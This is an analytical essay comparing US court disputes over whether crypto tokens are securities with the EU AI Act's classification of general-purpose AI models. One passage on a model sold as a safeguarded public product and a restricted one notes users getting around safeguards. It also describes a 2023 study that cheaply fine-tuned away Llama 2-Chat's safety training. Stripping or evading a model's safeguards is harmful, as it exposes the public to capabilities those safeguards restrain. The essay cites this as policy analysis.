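# Lessons from crypto token classification disputes for regulating general-purpose AI models

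## Tokens, general-purpose models and the labels regulators give them

Regulators label products to determine which rules apply to them, and crypto tokens and general-purpose AI models are unusually hard to label. Crypto tokens are digital units that people hold and trade on shared ledgers. US regulators and courts have argued since at least 2017 about which tokens count as securities, the legal class that includes shares and bonds. General-purpose AI models are the large models behind chatbots and many other products, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts them into classes with different duties. In both cases, a company releases software and other people decide much of how it is used.

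The token disputes have produced years of enforcement cases and rewritten guidance, while the AI rules have almost no record yet. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could start enforcing them against model providers only on 2 August 2026, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). People who classify models may be able to learn from the token disputes if the two problems are similar in the ways that matter.

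### What a token is and how it travels

The current US definition of a token comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices securities markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which polices futures markets. Their *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026) defines a token, or "crypto asset", as any digital representation of value on a cryptographically secured distributed ledger. The ledger, usually a blockchain, records who holds what. Many computers keep copies of it, and only someone with the right cryptographic key can move a given unit.

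Almost anything can be issued as a crypto token. Some tokens are used to pay transaction fees on the network they run on, some track the dollar, some represent shares in a company, and some do nothing beyond being fun to own. The developer chooses how many units will exist, who gets them and what they can do.

Typically the issuer, a company or a foundation close to the developers, creates the units and sells some to early backers, often before the network works. It uses the money to build the network. It may later sell more units to the public or give some away in what the industry calls an airdrop. Not every token starts with a sale. Bitcoin's network, for example, issues new units as a reward to the participants whose computers add transactions to the ledger.

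After that, holders can sell to each other, and exchanges list the token. A buyer on this secondary market rarely knows who the seller is, and the money goes to the previous holder, not to the issuer. Yet the issuer may still be developing the network, and its promises may be the only reason the buyer wants the token. The SEC and CFTC acknowledge that market participants, regulators and courts have disagreed about secondary trading in particular.

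### The Howey test

The US Securities Act of 1933 lists instruments that are rarely disputed, such as stocks and bonds, but it also lists the "investment contract", a term that Congress left undefined. The U.S. Supreme Court defined it in *Securities & Exchange Commission v. W. J. Howey Co* (1946), a case about orange groves.

The Howey Company owned large tracts of citrus land in Lake County, Florida. It planted about 500 acres a year, kept half and offered the other half to the public to help pay for more planting. A buyer received an ordinary deed to a narrow strip of land. A sister company then offered a service contract, generally for ten years with no right to cancel, under which it took full possession of the strip, tended the trees, and picked and sold the fruit. Buyers were free to hire someone else, but the sellers told them that a grove was not a feasible investment without service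 arrangements and praised their own service company. Over three years, 85% of the acreage sold came with the sister company's contract. Many buyers were guests at a hotel that the Howey Company ran beside the groves.

The SEC sued because the companies had registered nothing. Two lower courts saw a land sale and a separate agreement to manage the land. The Supreme Court looked at the package as a whole and found an investment contract, which it defined as a contract, transaction or scheme with these elements:

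1. **An investment of money.** The buyers paid a uniform price per acre, which varied only with the age of the planting.
2. **A common enterprise.** The companies pooled the fruit and sold it under their own names, and each owner received a share of the net profits. Most of the plots were too small to farm alone. Of 42 buyers in one period, 31 took less than five acres each, and those 31 averaged 1.33 acres.
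3. **An expectation of profits from the efforts of others.** The sellers told buyers that profits in the 1943–44 season had come to 20%, and that they could expect 10% a year over ten years. Most buyers were business and professional people from outside Florida who knew little about citrus. The service company had the skilled staff and 75 tractors. Owners could not even enter their land to market the crop without its consent.

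The 1946 opinion required profits to come "solely" from others' efforts, but courts have since read that word less strictly. Under the wording the SEC and CFTC now use, the buyer must reasonably expect profits from others' essential managerial efforts, meaning the work on which the success or failure of the enterprise depends. Clerical and technical upkeep does not count, even when the scheme could not run without it. The SEC also confirmed that a common enterprise is required, a point on which its position had long been unclear.

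Some details of the ruling matter a good deal for tokens. The Court looked to economic reality over form, so it did not matter that the paperwork consisted of deeds and service agreements. It also did not matter that citrus land has value of its own. The Court treated the offer as enough, because the companies had offered everyone an investment contract even though some buyers declined the service contract.

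Justice Frankfurter made a fair point in his dissent. Two courts had already examined the facts and found no investment contract. Every buyer had inspected the land first, and nine of 51 had gone without the company's service contract. He did not think Congress meant to catch "every innocent transaction" just because other sellers use similar arrangements to evade the Act. The majority preferred a flexible test that could adapt to new schemes. That flexibility makes evasion harder, but it also makes it harder for an honest seller to know in advance whether the Act covers a sale.

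### What follows from the label

In the US, anyone offering or selling a security must either find an exemption or register the offering with the SEC, which means publishing detailed information about the business and its finances. An honest mistake about the law does not excuse a seller, as the U.S. Supreme Court said in SEC v. Howey. Exchanges that list securities and brokers who handle them generally need to register with the SEC too, so whether a trading platform is operating lawfully can depend on how its tokens are classified.

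These duties don't apply to a token outside the class, though it may still count as a commodity under the statute the CFTC administers. Securities law generally doesn't cover things people buy to use or consume, whether physical or digital.

The EU instead wrote a law specifically for tokens, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), Regulation (EU) 2023/1114. A token that already qualifies as a financial instrument, such as a tokenised share, stays under ordinary EU financial law. MiCA sorts the tokens it covers into categories with different requirements. Someone who offers an ordinary token to the public must generally publish a white paper, a disclosure document with prescribed contents, and is liable for misleading statements in it. Issuers of tokens designed to hold a stable value by tracking a currency or other assets need authorisation and must hold assets to back the tokens.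 Exchanges and custodians need authorisation whichever of MiCA's categories they deal in. A single disputed label is therefore less likely to make an EU platform's whole business unlawful than an American one's.

### General-purpose models and the AI Act's two sortings

An AI model is the trained core of an AI product. It becomes an AI *system* once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The European Commission's help desk explains this distinction in its *Frequently Asked Questions* on the AI Act. The distinction is important because the Act classifies systems and models separately. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act implementation timeline* (2025), the Act regulates systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

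The Act classifies systems mostly by their intended use. It bans a short list of practices, including certain kinds of social scoring and, except for medical and safety reasons, the detection of employees' emotions. High-risk systems include those for sensitive uses in eight listed areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement, and those that serve as safety components of regulated products. Chatbots and deepfake tools are subject to lighter transparency requirements. The Act places no obligations on other systems, which were estimated to make up 85% of the total when the Commission was preparing its proposal.

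The European Commission's edition of *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model by its capabilities, regardless of how the provider markets it. The model must display significant generality, be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently and be suitable for integration into many different downstream products. The provider is the party that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Large generative models are the standard example of general-purpose models.

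The Act puts general-purpose models with systemic risk in a stricter class. According to the European Commission's edition of *Article 51*, a model enters this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above a certain amount of training compute, or if the Commission designates it. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A systemic risk is a risk specific to such capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and that can spread at scale through the products built on the model.

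The European Commission's edition of *Article 53* lists the core duties of all providers of general-purpose models. They must write technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. They must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model's weights (its trained parameters) openly under a free licence may skip both sets of documentation, unless the model has systemic risk.

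According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Article 55*, providers of models in the stricter class must also test them adversarially, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. They must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model.

These duties do not all apply yet. The EU's legislators changed the timetable in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. The position in December 2026 is as follows.

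| Class | Main duties | Do they apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Do not sell or use | Yes, since 2 February 2025; a ban on systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material followed on 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems | Risk management, data quality, logs, human oversight, registration | Not yet: from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
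| Systems with transparency duties | Tell people that they face an AI; mark generated content | Yes, since 2 August 2026; generators already on sale by then had until 2 December 2026 to add marking |
| Other systems | None | – |
| General-purpose models | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary | Yes, since 2 August 2025; models already on sale by then have until 2 August 2027 |
| Models with systemic risk | The same, plus notification, testing, mitigation, incident reports and security | Same dates as for other general-purpose models |

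The Commission can now fine model providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order corrections.

The capability classes already apply, but because of the delay, the largest part of the use-based sorting does not, including the rules that define which systems are high-risk. The high-risk class will not cover software for screening job applicants until December 2027. Even then, a system already on the market is exempt unless its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

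### One artefact, several legal characters

Tokens and general-purpose models pose a similar problem for regulators because each can have more than one legal character, depending on how people use it. A token can be used to pay network fees, and its issuer can also sell it as an investment in the issuer's future work. The same model can be part of a recipe assistant, which the AI Act barely regulates, and of software that ranks job applicants, which the Act treats as high-risk. The facts behind a label can also change after release. An issuer may finish or abandon its network, and a token created as a joke may acquire a real use. Other companies may retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and users may find abilities that its developer never tested. A label that was accurate at release can therefore be wrong a year later, even if the issuer or developer described the product honestly.

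The resemblance is still only an analogy. Howey has no authority over the AI Act, and a lesson from tokens carries over only where the two problems have the same structure. They clearly differ in one respect. An investment contract depends on how someone sells something, so an issuer can sometimes change a token's legal position by changing the deal. But a model is general-purpose however its provider markets it, and marketing it differently does not make it less capable.

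The plainest difference is that securities law mainly protects buyers from being misled, while systemic-risk rules mainly protect people who are not party to any sale. In *Howey*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited the statutory purpose of compelling full and fair disclosure, which rests on the idea that investors who know the facts can look after their own money. If a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, accurate documentation in the customer's hands does little for the patients, who never bought the model. So the Act requires providers of these models to reduce the risk as well as describe it.

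Token law is probably a better guide to the ordinary duties of general-purpose model providers than to systemic risk, because those duties include documentation for downstream companies and look much like disclosure to a buyer. When a model endangers people other than the buyer, a warning to the buyer cannot protect them as it protects investors in a securities offering, and a model wrongly left out of the stricter class may cause harm that a refund cannot repair.

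## Whether the label attaches to the token, the sale or the scheme

A judge deciding whether someone has sold a token as an unregistered security first has to choose what to classify, which could be the token itself, one sale of it, or the issuer's whole plan for raising money and getting the token to the public. The choice matters most for people who buy on an exchange, because they have no contract with the issuer. If only the issuer's own deals count, securities law doesn't reach their purchases, and an exchange can list the token without registering with the SEC. Federal trial judges gave conflicting answers between 2020 and 2024, and no appeals court had settled the question when the SEC dropped most of its crypto cases in 2025.

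### Telegram and the whole scheme

Telegram, the messaging company, raised $1.7 billion in early 2018 by promising 2.9 billion units of a future token, the Gram, to 175 institutions and wealthy individuals. It would deliver the Grams once it had built the blockchain for them. Telegram accepted that the purchase agreements were securities, and it claimed an exemption for private sales to wealthy investors. But it argued that the Grams themselves would be a commodity that buyers could resell to the public, because they would be a working currency by the time anyone received them.

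In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Telegram Group Inc*, Judge Castel (2020) treated Telegram's sale of Grams to the initial buyers and their expected resale to the public as a single scheme. First-round buyers had paid about $0.38 per Gram and second-round buyers about $1.33, while Telegram's pricing formula implied about $3.62 at launch. The discounts were attractive because buyers could sell to the public after launch, and second-round buyers could do so immediately. Every buyer had signed a warranty that they were not buying to resell, but the judge gave it little weight because the chance to resell was what let Telegram raise so much money. Telegram had also told buyers that it would build Gram wallets into its messaging app, which had about 300 million monthly users by the time of the ruling.

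He therefore treated the agreements, the delivery and the expected resales as one scheme, just as the Supreme Court had treated the land deeds and service contracts in Howey. He also judged the scheme as of 2018, when the parties made their bargain, rather than the delivery date, when Telegram said its role would be over.

Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that the security in the Telegram case was "not simply the Gram", which he called little more than a cryptographic sequence. He nevertheless barred Telegram from delivering any Grams, because delivery would have completed an unregistered public offering. Telegram gave up the project in May 2020 and soon afterwards agreed to return more than $1.2 billion to investors.

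This approach works well for a token that hasn't reached the public. Castel could follow a short chain from Telegram to the 175 buyers and on to the first wave of resales. He did not have to say what a Gram would be when one stranger sells it to another several years later. He also remarked that a cryptocurrency is unlikely to be a security if its users run the network.

### Ripple and the separate sales

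The SEC sued Ripple Labs, the issuer of XRP, in Manhattan federal court in December 2020, when the token had already been trading for years. In her July 2023 ruling, Judge Analisa Torres reasoned that a token, like an orange grove, is not in itself a contract, transaction or scheme, so she looked at how Ripple had distributed it. She reached different results for different methods of distribution. Reiners (2025), a Duke University lecturer, gives the amounts in *Prepared Statement for SEC's Crypto Task Force March 21, 2025 Roundtable*.

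| How Ripple distributed XRP | Amount | Torres's reasoning | Investment contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales to institutions under written contracts | $728 million | Buyers could expect Ripple to spend their money on improving the market for XRP and developing uses for its ledger | Yes |
| Ripple's own sales on exchanges | $757 million | Buyers did not know that they were buying from Ripple, so they had no reason to expect it to put their money to work | No |
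| Other distributions, such as pay for employees and grants to developers | $609 million in non-cash value | The recipients had not paid Ripple any money | No |

Torres added that Ripple's exchange sales made up less than 1% of worldwide XRP trading. Most people who bought XRP on an exchange had therefore put no money into Ripple.

Reiners objects that this gets investor protection backwards, because securities law then protects sophisticated institutions but not ordinary buyers on exchanges. The criticism is fair, since the registration rules exist mainly for people who can't demand information privately. The emphasis on the seller's identity is also odd, because someone who buys shares on a stock exchange doesn't know the seller either and still expects the company's work to raise the price. In Torres's defence, the Howey test depends on what buyers were led to expect, and Ripple's institutional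 customers had contracts and direct dealings with the company that exchange buyers lacked. She did not rule on resales between third parties, which she said would depend on the circumstances of each sale.

In August 2024 Judge Torres imposed a civil penalty of about $125 million on Ripple, as Law360 reported, and an injunction against further violations. The SEC had asked for nearly $2 billion. Both sides appealed. In 2025 they agreed to cut the penalty to $50 million and lift the injunction, but Torres refused. They dropped their appeals that August, so the full penalty and the split ruling stand.

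### Terraform and the exchange cases

Eighteen days after the Ripple decision, another judge in the same courthouse rejected its reasoning in a case against Terraform Labs. The company had issued several linked tokens, including UST, a coin meant to stay at one dollar, and LUNA, whose price could rise. Holders of UST could deposit it in a program called Anchor, which advertised returns of up to 20% a year. UST collapsed in May 2022.

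In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Terraform Labs Pte. Ltd*, Judge Rakoff (2023) declined to treat Terraform's coins differently according to how people had bought them. He reasoned that the Howey test does not distinguish between kinds of purchaser, and that someone who buys from a previous holder can rely on the issuer's public promises just as much as someone who buys from the issuer. The SEC's allegations made this easier to accept than it would have been for Ripple. According to Fintech and Digital Assets' *Ruling for SEC Clears Path for Continued Litigation in SEC v. Coinbase* (2024), the SEC alleged that Terraform had told investors that money from all purchases, wherever they took place, would flow back into its blockchain and benefit every holder.

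In the SEC's case against Terraform, Judge Rakoff accepted that a coin with no tie to an investment program or to the growth of Terraform's network would not be a security in itself. He thought the point hardly mattered, because the SEC had never alleged that Terraform's coins lacked such ties. In December 2023, after the pleading stage, he held that UST, LUNA and two related tokens were securities as a matter of law.

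The SEC had meanwhile sued the exchanges, and these cases were harder because an exchange makes none of the issuer's promises. The complaint against Coinbase named 13 tokens. Coinbase argued that a resale can't be an investment contract when the buyer gets no contractual rights against the issuer. Judge Failla rejected that argument in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Coinbase, Inc* in March 2024 and let most of the case go ahead. She saw no basis in Howey for separating direct purchases from purchases on the secondary market. She also rejected Coinbase's comparison with real estate, because land has value of its own, whereas a token earns its holder nothing unless an "ecosystem" creates demand for it. The issuers had promised to build that ecosystem. On this view, the buyer is using the token to invest in an enterprise.

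In June 2024, Judge Amy Berman Jackson in Washington allowed the SEC to pursue Binance over its own sales of its token, BNB, and over programs that paid returns on customers' tokens. She dismissed the claim about other people's resales of BNB because the SEC had not alleged enough facts to show that any of them met the Howey test. She also objected to the SEC's description of the token as the "embodiment" of the investment contract. She wrote that if a token stays a security as it passes between private owners who use it in various ways, the market has "no clear differentiating principle" for telling which tokens are securities.

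The split is narrower than it looks. Both judges were deciding whether the SEC's allegations, if true, amounted to a violation, and Jackson objected partly to what the complaint before her left out. A ruling against a third exchange, Kraken, falls somewhere in between. Reiners reports that in August 2024 Judge William Orrick of the federal court in San Francisco relied on the distinction between token and investment contract but still let the SEC argue that trades on Kraken were investment contracts. So a judge can hold that the token is not the security and also that a stranger's purchase on an exchange may be a securities transaction. People often treat what the security is and how far it extends as one question.

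Judge Failla thought the disagreement serious enough to let Coinbase seek an immediate appeal in January 2025. The SEC dropped the case the following month, before the appeals court could take it up.

### The SEC's separation of token from contract

In March 2026 the SEC adopted the distinction that Torres and Jackson had drawn. The SEC and CFTC now state that a token that isn't itself a security can be sold subject to an investment contract without becoming a security. They rely on older cases in which courts found investment contracts in sales of beavers, chinchillas and warehouse receipts for Scotch whisky, though nobody concluded that the goods themselves were securities.

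When the first buyer of a token sells it, the later buyer's expectations determine whether the investment contract goes with it. If that buyer would reasonably expect the issuer's promises to remain connected to the token, the resale is also a securities transaction and needs registration or an exemption. If not, the token trades outside securities law. A token can therefore stop being subject to securities law without any change to its code, for instance once the issuer has done what it promised.

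This is closer to Orrick's position than to the crypto industry's, since it rejects any rule that exchange trading automatically falls outside the law. It also lets the SEC reconcile results that would otherwise conflict. In 2022 a New Hampshire judge found that the company LBRY had offered its token, LBC, as an unregistered security. The SEC now lists LBC as a "digital commodity", along with XRP and SOL. It had treated SOL, the Solana network's token, as a security in its cases against Coinbase and Kraken. LBRY could have broken the law by the way it sold LBC even if LBC is now only something people use on a working network.

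The label does attach to the token itself in one case, when a company issues its shares as tokens. Each token is then a security, whoever holds it and whatever anyone said when selling it, because the shareholder's rights come with the token.

The SEC's view does not bind courts or private plaintiffs. In 2021, buyers sued Coinbase for listing unregistered securities. Judge Engelmayer (2026) decided the summary judgment motions in that case, *Underwood v. Coinbase Global, Inc*, in July 2026, four months after the SEC published its interpretation.

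### The case against separating them

Reiners argues that the chinchilla comparison breaks down for tokens. Buyers of orange groves needed a service contract to share in Howey's profits, and the vast majority of the world's grove owners had nothing to do with Howey. By contrast, the profit that Ripple offered its institutional customers was a rise in the price of XRP itself. Nobody could take part in that scheme without holding XRP, and anyone who held XRP took part whether or not they had dealt with Ripple. Since all units are interchangeable, Ripple could not raise the value of its customers' XRP without raising everyone else's. He concludes that XRP is itself a security, like a share, and not just the subject of one.

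Reiners also disputes how Torres and Jackson read the Telegram opinion. He argues that Castel did not exclude the Gram from the security by writing that it was "not simply the Gram", because the Gram was essential to the scheme and investors would profit by reselling it. Reiners is right about resales, which Castel expressly included. But the opinion defines the security as the full set of contracts, expectations and understandings around the Gram, which fits Jackson's reading better.

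Fungibility is the critics' best argument, and it does explain why an exchange buyer might care as much about Ripple's plans as an institution does. But many things rise in value for every owner because of one company's work, and most aren't securities. The SEC and CFTC make this point about collectibles, whose prices depend partly on what their creators do later. An investment is different because someone raised money by promising that work.

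The critics' view also requires looking beyond the token. If a token is a security because its price depends on its issuer's efforts, LBC should have stopped being one at some point after LBRY announced in October 2023 that it was shutting down, even though the network kept running and LBC's code hadn't changed. Reiners accepts that Bitcoin, which has no issuer to rely on, may fall outside the test. Both camps are therefore classifying a relationship between holders and a company. They disagree about how to tell when it has ended and who should bear the uncertainty in the meantime.

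That doubt is a drawback of the SEC's approach. An exchange cannot tell from a token whether a promise is still attached to it. For every token it lists, the exchange has to follow what the issuer has said and done and guess how a reasonable buyer would interpret it. A rule that labelled the token itself would be easier to apply, but it would also cover trades by people who have no interest in the issuer and only want to pay a network fee.

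### Models, systems and uses in the AI Act

The AI Act's drafters could classify more than one object. For example, when an employer screens job applicants with software, one company may have trained the underlying language model and another may have built the screening tool on it, while the employer decides whom to screen and how to use the scores. The Act puts different duties on each of the three, and a different fact triggers each one's duties.

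| Layer | What triggers the duties | Main articles | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Generality; for the stricter class, high-impact capabilities or designation by the Commission | 51 and 52 (classification and notification), 53 (documentation, copyright policy, training summary), 55 (testing, risk mitigation, incident reports, security) | The model's provider |
| System | Intended purpose, or a role as a safety component; for transparency duties, contact with people or generated content | 6 and Annex III (which systems are high-risk), 8 to 15 (requirements for them), 16 (their providers' duties), 50(1) and 50(2) (transparency) | The system's provider |
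| Use | What an organisation does with a system | 26 (follow the instructions, supervise, keep logs), 27 (assess the impact on fundamental rights, mainly for public services), 50(3) and 50(4) (disclose emotion recognition and deepfakes) | The "deployer", meaning the organisation that uses the system |

Article 5, which contains the bans, applies to the last two layers because it covers both selling a prohibited system and using one. Article 25 moves responsibility between parties. If the employer uses a general chatbot instead of the specialist tool to rank applicants, it changes the chatbot's intended purpose and becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system.

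Under the SEC's 2026 position, a token can be subject to an investment contract without becoming a security. In much the same way, a general-purpose model can be part of a high-risk system without becoming high-risk itself. In both cases the label applies to an arrangement built around the token or model, and the same token or model can also be part of other arrangements that do not need that label.

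The resemblance ends at the model layer, because Article 3(63) applies regardless of how a provider markets a model. If a provider licenses a model to hospitals and gives it to students for free, the model still has one classification, so Torres's method of classifying XRP by how it was sold does not work here. The closest equivalent in token law is the tokenised share, which is a security no matter who holds it.

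### One model, two products

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to the company's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, they are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

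A regulator who follows Torres would treat Fable and Mythos as two objects. They have different buyers and terms, and they pose different risks to outsiders, because a member of the public who asks Fable for help breaking into a network should get less than a vetted security firm gets from Mythos. If the safeguards work, it would be wasteful to hold the public product to rules written for the restricted one, or to deny security firms a tool because it would be dangerous if everyone could use it.

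The case for treating Fable and Mythos as one object is that the dangerous abilities belong to the model, and only the safeguards keep the public from using them. A user who gets around Fable's safeguards has, for that purpose, something close to Mythos. A thief who steals the weights gets the same abilities under either product name. A regulator who looked only at Fable's ordinary behaviour would underestimate the harm that could follow if the safeguards failed.

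The AI Act handles this reasonably well because it can give both answers. At the model layer, there is almost certainly one object. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models treat anything a provider does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so even if Anthropic retrained Fable to be more cautious, that would not create a second model. The safety testing that Article 55 requires therefore has to cover what the model can do when the safeguards are loose or absent. The safeguards count as measures to reduce risk, but they don't change the model's classification.

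Fable and Mythos can be two products at the system layer, but the difference between them hardly matters there, because Annex III lists uses such as recruitment and law enforcement and does not mention skill at hacking. An employer that ranks applicants with Fable will be operating a high-risk system, but a security firm that probes a client's network with Mythos probably will not, even though Anthropic restricts Mythos because of its hacking skill. The high-risk list was written to protect applicants, patients, students and others from bad decisions about them, so this isn't a flaw in the list, but the list can't substitute for a classification of the model.

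Restricting access to Mythos doesn't take it out of the AI Act either, because the Act has no equivalent of the private-sale exemption that Telegram tried to use. Supplying a model to a few chosen customers in the EU in the course of business still counts as making it available on the market. That makes sense for a rule meant to protect people other than the customers.

The two-product arrangement depends on Anthropic keeping the weights on its own servers. If the weights were downloadable, Anthropic could still publish them under two names, but it could not keep the products apart. A downloaded copy would not include any filter that runs on Anthropic's servers. Caution trained into the weights would last longer, but not by much. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish undid the safety training in Meta's Llama 2-Chat models, including the largest, with a single graphics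 processor and under $200 per model. After that kind of release, a regulator would have to assume that everyone has the least restricted version. The Commission's power under Article 93 to have a model withdrawn or recalled would also be much weaker, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### Harms of the sale and hazards of the thing

The token cases mostly concern the harm issuers do by misleading buyers when they sell tokens. That harm depends on what buyers were led to expect, so it makes sense to classify the transaction or the scheme. This puts the duty on the party that has the information, and not on people who later use the token for something unrelated. The judges' disagreement about exchange trading was over how far the seller's influence on expectations extends.

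A model's ability to help an attacker doesn't depend on anyone's expectations. If a developer posts the weights for free, says nothing about them and then goes out of business, a court applying Howey would find no sale or promise, and so nothing to classify, but the model could still write the same malicious code. If a token's issuer disappears, however, the relationship that the law was regulating can end.

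The fungibility argument against the SEC is more persuasive for models than for tokens. Reiners has to show that each unit of XRP carries a link to Ripple's efforts, and that link can fade. Every copy of a set of weights plainly has the same abilities, and they don't wear off. For hazards that come from those abilities, the label belongs on the weights, and labels on systems and uses can only supplement it.

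The terms of access still matter while a developer hosts its own model, because users receive answers but not the weights, and the developer can vet customers, watch for abuse and cut people off. A regulator can reasonably treat supervised access for a hospital laboratory as a different risk from anonymous public access. That difference lasts only as long as the developer keeps control of the weights, which no label can guarantee.

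The AI Act's approach is also partly transactional. A provider's duties apply to the general-purpose models it places on the EU market. Recital 97 says they should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. That exception would make sense for harms that arise in selling a model. But someone who steals the weights of an internal model gets all of its capabilities, even though the developer never offered it to anyone.

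## How sellers' statements and intended purpose decide the class

If the label attaches to a deal, a regulator has to work out what the deal was, and the best evidence is usually what the issuer told buyers. Under the SEC and CFTC's March 2026 interpretation, a token that isn't itself a security becomes subject to an investment contract when its issuer attracts investors by promising essential managerial efforts from which they could reasonably expect a profit. Similarly, whether the EU classifies an AI system as high-risk depends largely on the purpose its provider describes.

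### How marketing creates an investment contract

Suppose a company sells a token that people will be able to spend on online file storage once the company has built the storage network. Whether the sale involves an investment contract depends partly on who makes the promises. The SEC counts promises from the issuer, its affiliates and its agents. Because only the issuer decides what work it will do, the SEC doesn't count predictions by outsiders, such as token holders or popular video creators, unless the issuer authorises them to speak or they collude with it. Statements by a promoter whom the company pays to repeat its talking points would probably count as the company's own.

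The promise also has to reach the buyer before or during the sale. If the storage company sells tokens in March and announces in June that it will build a mobile app, the announcement doesn't turn the March sales into investment contracts. But if the company sells more of its tokens in July, those buyers can rely on the June announcement, so the July sales could be securities transactions.

The SEC accepts statements made in written or oral agreements, private messages to buyers, public regulatory filings, and documents that clearly come from the issuer (such as a white paper), and on any website or social media account the issuer regularly uses to communicate. For a statement made anywhere else, it considers how widely the statement spread, by what means, and how the issuer normally communicates.

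Finally, the promise has to be fairly specific. The SEC gives the example of an issuer that promises to make its token usable and publishes a business plan with milestones, a timeline, staff, funding and an explanation of how holders will profit. That would probably create a reasonable expectation of profit, while a vague promise with no milestones or funding probably would not. The SEC adds that no single activity necessarily settles the matter, and buyers must still have invested money in a common enterprise.

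The rule about third parties is sensible. Without it, a company could face legal duties because of claims that strangers made, and enthusiastic fans could make any token look like a security. The rule will be hard to apply, though, because token projects rarely have a clear boundary between the company and its supporters. Founders post from personal accounts, and volunteers who run the discussion groups often own the token. It could be unclear whether a founder's offhand remark about the price counts as a statement by the company.

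### Bought to use or bought to profit

The emphasis on marketing comes partly from the Supreme Court's 1975 decision in *United Housing Foundation v. Forman*, which concerned Co-op City, a subsidised housing cooperative in the Bronx. Families had to buy 18 shares in the cooperative for each room of their apartment, at $25 a share, so a four-room apartment required $1,800. An information bulletin had estimated monthly charges of about $23 a room. By 1974 they were nearly $40, and 57 residents sued for securities fraud. They argued that the shares were securities, partly because the cooperative called them "stock".

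The Court disagreed because the residents had been looking for somewhere to live. Their shares paid no dividends, and anyone who moved out had to offer them back to the cooperative at the original price. As the SEC and CFTC note, the Court also pointed out that the bulletin never tried to attract investors with the prospect of profits and repeatedly described the project as nonprofit. The Court held that securities law does not apply when a buyer wants to use or consume the purchase.

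In 2017 Kik Interactive, a Canadian messaging company, sold a token called Kin and later defended itself with a similar argument. The sale raised about $50 million from wealthy investors and about as much from the public. Kik described Kin as a currency that people would spend in its messaging app and eventually in many others. The SEC sued, and in September 2020 Judge Alvin Hellerstein of the federal court in Manhattan ruled against Kik without a trial.

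Kik's chief executive had toured several cities to promote the sale. He told audiences that the supply of Kin was limited and that its value would rise if demand grew. Kik promised to build the network that would create that demand. When buyers received their tokens, there was almost nothing to spend them on. Hellerstein did not accept that people had bought Kin to use it, because its uses depended on work that Kik had yet to do. Kik agreed to pay a $5 million penalty.

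Both courts compared the marketing with what buyers could actually do. The cooperative's claim to be nonprofit was credible because the resale rule left residents almost no way to make a profit. Kik's description of Kin as a currency was not credible, because buyers could trade Kin but could hardly spend it. The seller's words matter most when people could plausibly buy a product either to use it or to profit from it, as is often the case with a working token. A person might buy a storage token to store files, to sell it at a higher price, or both.

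Kik would probably lose under the 2026 interpretation too. Its chief executive made the promises in public before the sale, and a white paper explained how the company would develop Kin. A company that sells the same unfinished token but explains its plans less well presents a harder case.

### The incentive to say less

Two hypothetical companies each raise $20 million for a storage network by selling tokens. The first publishes a budget, a timetable and the names of its engineers, and explains why the token should become more valuable. The second says only that it will change storage forever. Under the SEC and CFTC interpretation, the first has probably sold an investment contract and must register it or find an exemption. The second may have no duties under securities law, even though its buyers know much less about how their money will be spent.

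The same interpretation encourages issuers who make promises to describe the work clearly, give a timeline and milestones, explain what resources they need and announce when they finish. This advice is good for buyers, but the details it asks for are very close to those that make a promise count in classification, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a cautious client to publish less.

The timing and channel rules also create loopholes. An issuer could sell quietly to the public and make its ambitious promises afterwards. It could also give large investors a detailed plan in private and tell everyone else very little. The large investors would have an investment contract, but the public might not, because the plan never reached them. Reiners complained that the Ripple ruling had the same effect, protecting institutions better than ordinary buyers.

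The best defence of the vagueness rule is that liability should depend on what the issuer told buyers. Securities law requires people who raise money for a business to give investors the facts about it, and a company with no real plan has few facts to register. The law doesn't guarantee that a purchase will be sensible, and someone who buys a token because of a slogan is speculating on other buyers' enthusiasm, much like someone who buys a collectible. The rule also protects people who never meant to raise investment, such as a hobbyist who releases a token and says that it might be fun to add features later. Buyers can partly protect themselves by paying less for a token whose issuer won't explain its plans.

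That defence works well for the hobbyist but not for the second storage company. People rarely give a team $20 million without expecting it to do something with the money, and courts applying Howey are supposed to look past a deal's form to its economic reality. A large sum held by one company is evidence of what buyers expected, and so is the issuer's own stake. In the LBRY case, the judge reasoned that the company's large retained holding signalled to buyers that it would work to raise the price.

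The SEC says that its account of which promises matter doesn't determine what the antifraud rules cover. But those rules only cover fraud involving securities. If the promises were too vague to create an investment contract, and nothing else makes the token a security, the SEC has no securities fraud to pursue. The CFTC can still pursue fraud in the sale of commodities, and states can enforce their own consumer laws. But neither the CFTC nor the states would usually have required the company to publish its finances before it took buyers' money.

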